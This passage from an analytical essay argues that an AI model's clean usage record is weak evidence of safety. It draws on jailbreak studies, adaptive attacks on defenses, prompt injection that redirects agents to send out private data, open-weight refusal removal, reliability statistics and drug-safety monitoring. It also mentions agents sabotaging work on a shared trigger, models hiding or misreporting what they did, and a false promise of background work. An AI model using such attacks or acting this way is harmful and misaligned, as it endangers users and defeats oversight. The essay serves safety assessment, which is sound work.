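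The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures, which raises p. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models and compared attacks made in one message with attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by about 35 percentage points against Nova Lite.

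### When an attack becomes public

Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day and gives dangerous instructions in 100 of them. After weeks of work, someone finds a prompt that gets it to give such instructions half the time and posts the prompt on a forum. The next day 20,000 people paste it into the chatbot, which gives dangerous instructions about 10,000 more times. The failure rate has risen about a hundredfold, although only 0.002% of the traffic has changed.

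Finding the prompt may have taken thousands of attempts, but a forum reader can get it to work in about two. The model's average record doesn't reflect this risk, because no one had used the prompt before it was found.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreak severity that takes this into account. One of its four criteria is how easily someone can obtain the technique (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so the same jailbreak counts as more severe once it is widely available online.

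### Defenses against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defense on a fixed list of known jailbreaks. This makes results easy to compare, but a real attacker sees how the defense responds and changes the next attempt. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tailored attacks to each of 12 published defenses, using automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defenses, whereas the papers that introduced the defenses had mostly reported rates near zero.

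The gap was particularly clear for two defenses that add instructions to the prompt. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95%. The competitors produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defenses and 178 on the other.

These results don't mean that attacks on commercial chatbots succeed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense by itself, whereas large developers combine several. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not what resources that would take. But a defense's low failure rate against past attacks is evidently poor evidence of how well it will withstand future ones.

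### How long experts need

The effort an attack takes is easier to judge from the UK AI Security Institute's records, because its staff attack complete systems and record how long each attack takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known flaw that got the first system to answer questions about biological weapons. Doing the same to the second system required a new technique and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. Even so, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

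The improvement is uneven. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's attack team, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Greater capability doesn't seem to help much by itself. Across the models in one public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

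The pattern has continued with newer models. On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Davies wrote that the institute's staff had developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the jailbreak drew harmful answers to single questions, and the team reported substantial progress toward a universal one. At the end of the month, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

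The strongest results for the defense come from classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the user's input and the model's output and block harmful exchanges. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a model guarded by prototype classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions with one technique. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless questions. A more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

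In 2026, Anthropic described a new generation of classifiers that adds only about 1% to a model's computation. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past them over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the system, reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

Anthropic expresses the single vulnerability as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. This rate fairly measures how hard the testers had to search, but it doesn't predict how often the system will fail in use, because an attacker who found the same vulnerability could exploit it as many times as the company allowed.

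### Instructions planted in documents

An attack can come from someone other than the user. An agent that reads web pages, emails or files may come across text that someone has planted to redirect it, for instance to make it send private data to a stranger. Researchers call this prompt injection. An honest user can expose the agent to it by asking an ordinary question that leads the agent to a page containing such text. One planted text on a popular page can reach thousands of agents.

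Models have become much better at ignoring known attacks of this kind. On OpenAI's tests with text planted in connected services such as email, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On harder tests involving web search and other tools, it rose from 0.423 to 0.910. If a score of 0.910 means that 9% of the attacks succeed, a page carrying a typical attack would still redirect about 900 of every 10,000 agents that read it, unless another safeguard stopped them.

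Both tests use known attacks. Zhan and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to eight published defenses against prompt injection and got past every one more than half the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which summarizes their results, argues that improving a detector's score on a fixed test rarely makes it measurably harder to evade. The paper recommends relying on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

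*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of web-browsing agents as still limited. Its tests give attackers up to ten rounds of feedback from the agent they are attacking. They also include attackers who reuse pages built to fool a different agent, which would let someone prepare an attack without alerting the target's developer.

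### What defenders can do

Freezing also helps defenders, because a developer can replay a jailbreak to check that a new filter stops it, without retraining the model. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards off, the best jailbreak let the model complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as its normal score. That fell to 10.0% with the first version of the safeguards and to zero after OpenAI strengthened them.

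Developers can also repair safeguards quickly after release. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which led the US government to restrict the model for a time. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do, and that the new classifier interrupts harmless programming more often. A 99% block rate would be less impressive for a more dangerous technique. If 1% of independent attempts got through, an attacker who made 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says what gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need.

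Account bans address this problem by limiting k. Suppose the developer closes any account after ten harmful attempts, and the attacker is making the earlier request with a p of 0.001. Each account has about a 1% chance of success, so the attacker will need around 100 accounts. Each attempt also gives the developer a chance to catch the attacker. OpenAI's monitoring for cyber misuse caught 80.6% of a set of deliberately difficult examples. If each attempt independently had that chance of detection, an attacker would have less than a one in ten million chance of making ten attempts unnoticed. But the attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who discovers a kind of request that the monitor misses can keep using it.

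Long attacks are even harder to carry out. OpenAI points out that serious hacking with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attacker who has to get past the safeguards separately at each of 50 steps, with a 90% chance of success each time, will complete the whole attack about once in 200 tries. Universal jailbreaks remove this protection, so OpenAI concentrates on finding them. Some of those that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 kept working throughout long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find more like them.

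By OpenAI's account, it and the institute had worked the same way in 2025, when the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. Strengthening a model in this way depends on the developer hearing about an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Wide release may help by bringing in more defenders, as AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues, though it concedes that delaying the first models capable of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the risk in the short term.

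These remedies are valuable, but a customer who relies on them is trusting the developer to respond quickly as well as trusting the model's record.

### The price of an attack

If each independent attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p dollars on average to get a first success. This amount could serve as a measure of safety that doesn't depend on what ordinary users send.

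FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, made such estimates for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its software combined known techniques into many different attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybercrime. Finding a universal attack that drew harmful information in every area cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The software found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way.

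The UK AI Security Institute also kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are compatible, because the institute's experts had inside information and FAR.AI was simulating an attacker who put in little effort. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. A price therefore applies only to a particular kind of attacker, and while $14,000 might deter a bored teenager, it is unlikely to deter a criminal gang or a government.

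Models have clearly become more resistant to jailbreaks at the companies that work on it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals alone aren't enough. If attempts were independent, the average number needed for a success would rise only from about two and a half to about twelve. Most of the difficulty for attackers has to come from outer defenses, such as classifiers and bans.

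If one model costs $14,000 to break and another costs $58, most attackers who could use either will choose the second. The first model's good record will then partly reflect the availability of a cheaper target.

### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights helps honest users. A hospital, for example, can then run the model on its own machines and freeze the entire system.

But publishing the weights removes most of the remedies against attackers. The attacker runs the serving system and can leave out the filters and monitors. The developer has no account to ban and no log to examine, and only computing power limits the number of attempts. The developer can offer a corrected version, but can't make anyone use it or recall the copies already downloaded. The attacker also doesn't have to keep the weights frozen. As the UK AI Security Institute notes, further training can cheaply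 remove a model's tendency to refuse, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. Premise 1 is false from the first day for an attacker who does this. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Developers might instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to unlock. The institute reports early evidence that this can work, though how well it works in practice is unclear. Without such a measure, strong safeguards on closed models mainly delay attackers until open models catch up. The institute cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025.

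### Quiet periods

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by its classifiers. It deliberately left the classifiers unchanged, so this was a test of a frozen system. Nobody got through all eight levels of the challenge in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. In all, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held over 300,000 chats.

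Anyone who judged the system by its first five days would have seen a perfect record, and the system was no weaker when attackers got past it on the sixth. By then they had had more time, as well as feedback from an automated grader, which real attackers wouldn't have. Anthropic notes that in real use it could also have investigated suspicious users and updated the classifiers.

Outside a contest, a period with no reported successful attacks is even harder to interpret. The model may be very hard to break, nobody capable may have tried, or someone may have succeeded and kept the method secret. The incentive to attack can also change. Few people would plant instructions for an agent that only summarizes recipes, but if the same model later gets access to bank accounts, its clean record won't deter attackers.

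Attackers' tools also improve while the weights stay the same. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues described existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans. By August 2026, OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks through repeated practice, and was using it to test its own systems. If criminals get similar tools, an old model that once took an expert seven hours to break may take a novice a few minutes. A developer can partly guard against this by attacking its old models again with each new tool, and by publishing how many hours skilled people have spent trying to break them.

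## What failure-free use can prove

The argument from the record is strongest when nobody attacks the model, its traffic and serving system never change, each conversation is independent of the others, and someone checks them all without missing a failure. If a particular kind of failure never happens in n conversations under these conditions, its rate could still be above zero, but only up to a limit.

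### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n conversations in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely, so we can set aside any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is very close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np ≈ 3 and

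p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 333 million | 3 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record alone can't show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

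The once-in-10-million failure described earlier has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million conversations. A developer would have to check 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would turn up in ChatGPT's traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, about 100,000 failure-free conversations would support that prediction, but it doesn't cover a once-in-10-million failure, which is 300 times rarer than the 0.003% rate.

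### Even odds

The rule of three identifies the failure rates that would rarely produce a clean record, but it doesn't give the chance that the next million conversations will also be clean. To calculate that chance, an assessor has to start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence comes in, which is the Bayesian approach.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for an assessor who starts out ignorant, treating every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favors low rates. For any given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the assessor's belief gives

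P(no failure for another t hours) = ∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. The same formula works for conversations. After a million clean ones, there is a 91% chance that the next 100,000 will all be clean, a 50% chance for the next million and a 0.1% chance for the next billion.

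Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is rather unrealistic, since an assessor usually knows something about how a system was built. So they also considered an assessor who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the assessor had to give the program a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test, because 1,000 hours without a failure would add only four percentage points.

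### A billion hours

Engineers have argued about this for decades because of aircraft. Civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini, who call such requirements "ultra-high", cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the even-odds result, an assessor with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours without failure to give a system even odds of running a billion more without one.

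Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Fixing each fault as it appears isn't enough to establish very high reliability, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control program, total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times.

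AI developers are in a much better position in one respect, because they can run an enormous number of copies of a model. A service that handles a billion conversations a day could, in principle, collect enough evidence in one day to bound the failure rate at 3 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests feasible for other software. They thought this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the tests would recognize a failure. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish.

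But collecting evidence from a billion real conversations exposes real users before that evidence exists, and aviation regulators want evidence before passengers board. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that self-driving cars face the same circular problem, because only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about their safety, and that uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify.

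### What other evidence adds

A short record can support a strong claim if there are other good reasons to trust the system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much difference such reasons make for self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the US were involved in about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe.

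Now suppose the assessor begins with confidence θ that the car meets a much stricter goal, ε deaths per mile, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining possibilities. This assumption is that a car that misses the goal is only just worse than the required rate p, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from a good one. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then

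n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set ε at a hundredth of the human rate. An assessor with 90% initial confidence then needs only 69 million failure-free miles, while one with 10% needs 476 million, which is more than the rule of three requires. At 95%, the formula gives zero miles because the assessor already believes the claim.

The 90% initial confidence would need its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Understanding the model would be one of the best sources of initial confidence, but the argument from the record is meant to work even if nobody understands it. A developer can still get some confidence from tests before release and from safeguards around the model, though such assessments can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini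 give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

Initial confidence can also improve on even odds. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has no tendency to sabotage its work, and has no idea how often it would do so otherwise. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest chance of future success consistent with such beliefs. By its formula, after any number of clean tasks, there is at least an 83% chance that the same number again will be clean. For a thousand times as many tasks, the guaranteed figure is just over 50%, about where the assessor started. In the worst case, the model sabotages its work too rarely to have done so yet, but often enough that it eventually will.

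### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers call a system "proven in use" when its service record is good enough to count as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues note that two industrial standards, IEC 61508 and EN 50129, include such arguments. The amount of evidence needed can be manageable. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) take the strictest safety level in IEC 61508 to mean that a system such as a reactor's emergency shutdown must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support the claim that a system meets that limit.

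The conditions that Schäbe and Braband set for such arguments are harder to meet. The bound of 3/n can be far too low if failures aren't independent, if traffic changes, or if some failures go unrecorded.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of sabotaging its work. If the copies fail independently, there will be about one incident a day, and the company will soon notice. Now suppose that all the copies respond to the same trigger, such as a particular news story, which has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving each day. The average is still one incident per day, but all million copies fail on the same day. After 1,000 days, there is a 99.9% chance that no incident has occurred. The company might then treat its billion clean agent-days as independent trials and conclude that the rate is below 3 in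 a billion, when it has only 1,000 independent trials and the true rate is over 300 times higher.

Most correlation is milder than this. Salako and Zhao use a model with one extra number, the chance c that a failure on one run is followed by a failure on the next. Failures then come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − c), and the rule of three becomes approximately

p ≈ 3/[n(1 − c)]

If c is 0.9, the bound is ten times higher than it would be for independent runs.

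Using different systems to check one another helps less than it would if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each answer. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that experiments with separately written programs found much smaller gains, partly because an input that is hard for one team's program tends to be hard for another's. The same problem seems likely when one AI model checks another that learned from similar data.

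Salako and Zhao also found that a long perfect record can reduce confidence. Their assessor starts out 75% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Every success adds confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but if the assessor has some doubt about this, confidence rises at first and eventually falls, because a very long perfect run begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that someone is missing the failures.

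Confidence levels off instead if the system might be completely free of faults, as a very simple reactor protection program could be. Nobody could reasonably expect a chatbot to be faultless, so a billion conversations without a recorded error should make people suspicious of the recording. A few isolated failures can be more reassuring, since they show that the tests can produce failures and that someone is noticing them.

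### When traffic changes

The rule of three describes only the mix of inputs that produced the record. Adding the earlier limit on what a change in traffic can do, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/n + d

Here d is the fraction of traffic that has changed. After a billion failure-free conversations, the bound is 3 in a billion. If one conversation in a million is then replaced by something new, the bound rises to about 1 in a million. A larger record hardly helps, because d doesn't shrink as n grows.

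An assessor might still have reasons to think the new traffic is no more dangerous than the old. Zhao and colleagues considered a self-driving car that has driven 69 million failure-free miles in one city, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver there, and then moves to another. The car needs about 19 million more failure-free miles if the assessor is 99% sure the second city is no more dangerous for it, and about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure.

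The second figure is higher than the 69 million needed in the first city because the assessor starts with a weaker belief. In the first city, the assessor began with 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than a human, but in the second, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse than before. The same figures apply if the car stays in one city and the company updates its software.

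### Failures that nobody records

If a developer's checks catch only a share s of failures, a clean record of n conversations supports an upper bound of about 3/(ns) on the failure rate. At 10% detection, the bound is ten times higher than with perfect detection. Developers usually estimate s by measuring how often the checks catch known failures. This works poorly for the failures that matter most to Amodei, in which a model deceives people about what it has done. For a failure that leaves no sign in the log, s is zero and the record supports no bound, however many conversations it covers.

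Even when someone notices every failure, the log may describe them too vaguely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plans. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. The paper shows that if the log counts failures without giving their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A chatbot's log would have the same problem if it counted refusals of harmless questions together with answers to dangerous ones.

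The outcome also doesn't always show whether there was a failure. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary. To find out, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done if the monitor hadn't braked, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

### One catastrophe against a billion successes

A rough bound on the failure rate is often good enough for ordinary failures, but it can be useless for catastrophes. Suppose each conversation is worth a dollar to the user, and a catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars. After a billion clean conversations, the model's record is still compatible with a catastrophe rate of 3 in a billion, which would mean an expected loss of $3,000 per conversation. Showing that the benefits outweigh the risk would take about 3 trillion clean conversations.

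For an assessor who starts out ignorant, the even-odds formula shows how long a record it would take to meet Clymer and colleagues' limit of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe:

t₀/(t₀ + t) ≥ 0.999, so t₀ ≥ 999t

To justify one more year of use from the record alone, the developer would need 999 years of failure-free use at the same volume, which is longer than any model will stay in service. The developer also can't estimate the rate of catastrophes by waiting for a few to happen, as it could with invented sources or rude replies.

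Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, suggest estimating the chance of an accident over a limited period, such as the next year, instead of trying to prove a tiny accident rate. A company would start with a small fleet and expand it only as fast as its accident-free record justified. But this approach also relies on some initial confidence in the system's safety. Without it, the formula above would allow a developer with 999 days of clean use just one more day.

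Another response is to design the whole system so that it doesn't depend on such extreme reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for British nuclear power stations under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate systems. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to limit what it can access, so that the company could survive the agent's worst failure.

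### Forecasting from near misses

A clean record doesn't show whether any of the successes came close to failure. With a frozen model, testers can measure how close by running the same input many times or, for a particular harmful sentence, by calculating its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

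Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They take the inputs with the ten highest failure probabilities in the test and convert each probability f to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln f). If 1 in n inputs scores at least ψ, then for many kinds of distribution the highest scores should lie near a straight line:

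ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten inputs and extend the line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the worst 1 in 100 fail at least once in 10^6 tries, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in inputs, so the worst input in 10,000 should fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The tester might make this forecast without ever having seen a failure.

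Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average miss was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced these 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs.

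The method did better at predicting how common the worst requests would be, though its predictions were still off by a factor of about six or seven on average. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

This improves on counting failures, and it depends on frozen weights, since a tester can't measure an input's failure probability if the model keeps changing. But the researchers never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their test, because checking the answer would have taken too many resources. They suggest that going from 1,000 inputs to a billion, a millionfold increase, needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That seems optimistic, given that the line is fitted to ten points.

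The test inputs and the later ones also came from the same source, so the results don't cover changes in traffic or attackers who adapt. And the line can predict only failures that follow the same pattern as the near misses. A test of 1,000 ordinary inputs would almost certainly contain none of the obscure files in the earlier example, and its ten worst cases would give no hint of them.

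## AI usage monitoring compared with drug safety monitoring

As with AI models, nobody records every harm that a drug causes. Doctors still prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they don't understand, relying on trials, reports of suspected harm and studies of health records. Medicine needs all three because each misses harms that another can find. According to premise 4, AI models can earn trust on the same kind of evidence.

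### Trials and reports

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases before they can sell it. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take it so researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, researchers test it on perhaps a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they randomly assign a larger number of patients to receive the drug or a comparison such as a placebo, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug.

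Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that these studies generally have no more than 3,000 participants and leave out many of the people who will later take the drug, such as those with several illnesses. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 3,000 patients had could still affect one patient in 1,000. If 10 million people took the drug, there could be 10,000 cases.

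Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Patients, doctors and manufacturers can report a reaction if they only suspect that a drug caused it. A report describes the patient, the reaction, the dose and batch, any other drugs and what happened afterward. The FDA and its European counterpart put these "spontaneous reports" into large databases, using a standard medical vocabulary so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same reaction.

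### Comparing reports

A thousand reports about a drug may just mean that millions of people take it. Analysts therefore look at what share of a drug's reports mention a particular reaction, and compare that with the share for all other drugs. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

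Liver failure makes up 3% of the reports for drug A and 0.5% of the rest. The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = (30 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 6

If drug A were typical, about five of its reports would mention liver failure instead of 30. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction is worth investigating if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests the excess isn't due to chance.

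The calculation can work well even when many reports are missing. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. But if doctors leave out the same share of every kind of report, the ratio stays at 6. The ratio becomes misleading when the shares differ. If newspapers write about drug A and liver failure, doctors may start reporting cases they would once have ignored, and the ratio will rise though the drug is no more dangerous. If drug A instead attracted 1,000 new reports of a harmless rash, liver failure would make up only 1.5% of its reports, and the ratio would fall to 3.

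A ratio of 6 also doesn't mean that drug A makes liver failure six times as likely, because the database doesn't record how many people took it. Thirty cases among 10,000 patients would be alarming, but 30 among 10 million might be fewer than would have occurred without the drug.

A high ratio is therefore only a reason to look more closely. Doctors can stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away and, if it is safe enough, restart it to see whether the reaction comes back. Researchers can also use insurance and hospital records, which show who was prescribed the drug and who later fell ill. These records supply the missing number of patients and a group to compare them with. The comparison can still mislead because doctors choose drugs to suit the patient. If they give a gentler painkiller to frailer patients, those patients will have more heart attacks even if the painkiller is harmless.

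### Rofecoxib

In 1999, the drug company Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx. Merck had designed it to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers, but it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

A trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, gave an early warning. About 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or rofecoxib had raised it.

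A later trial did have a placebo group, though it was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide in September 2004.

Spontaneous reports are a poor way to detect a harm like this because heart attacks are common even without the drug. At the trial's rates, a million patients would have about 15,000 of these events in a year, of which about 7,800 would have happened without the drug. No doctor could tell which were the extra ones, and few would suspect an arthritis pill when a 65-year-old had a heart attack. A rare and distinctive reaction, such as the skin disease that carbamazepine can cause, is far easier to link to a drug.

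A controlled comparison can reveal a drug's harm even if no one suspects the drug. The sample-size formula used earlier to compare two versions of a model gives about 3,400 patient-years in each group to distinguish a rate of 1.50 from a rate of 0.78, and the trial had slightly over 3,000.

In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues found a similar result in the health records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer. The odds of serious heart disease were about 1.6 times as high for patients on rofecoxib as for those on a similar drug, celecoxib. Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States.

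Some of the harms people worry about from chatbots resemble this one. Many people become depressed, lose money on a bad investment or leave a partner for reasons unrelated to AI. If a model made one of these slightly more likely, neither its users nor their doctors would have much reason to suspect the model.

### What developers collect

Unlike drug regulators, AI developers have a log of what their product did. They search it mostly with classifiers and with larger models that read whole conversations. Users also submit complaints and ratings.

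A classifier detects only the kinds of problems its designers anticipated. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to find others. AI judges search old ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then assess whether the model did something to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, the model had promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. The judges also found problems that users hadn't noticed.

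Users' mood is a useful clue, but a model that flatters people may harm them without upsetting them. Doubling the chance of finding a violation also doesn't help much when violations are extremely rare.

Privacy limits how much of the logs employees can read. Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, partly addresses this by having a model summarize each conversation without personal details. It then groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations, and Clio discards groups that come from too few people. This protects users and still shows broad patterns, but Clio could discard the evidence of a strange failure that happened to only three people.

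### The base-rate problem

Suppose a service has 100 million conversations, and a serious failure occurs in 1,000 of them. Its classifier flags 90% of the real failures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the other conversations (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |

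The classifier catches 900 failures but raises about 100,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 112 marks a real failure. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 8,400 hours, or a year's work for four people.

Most of the classifier's flags are false because the failure is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a failure, the same classifier would catch 90,000 failures, and nearly half its flags would be correct.

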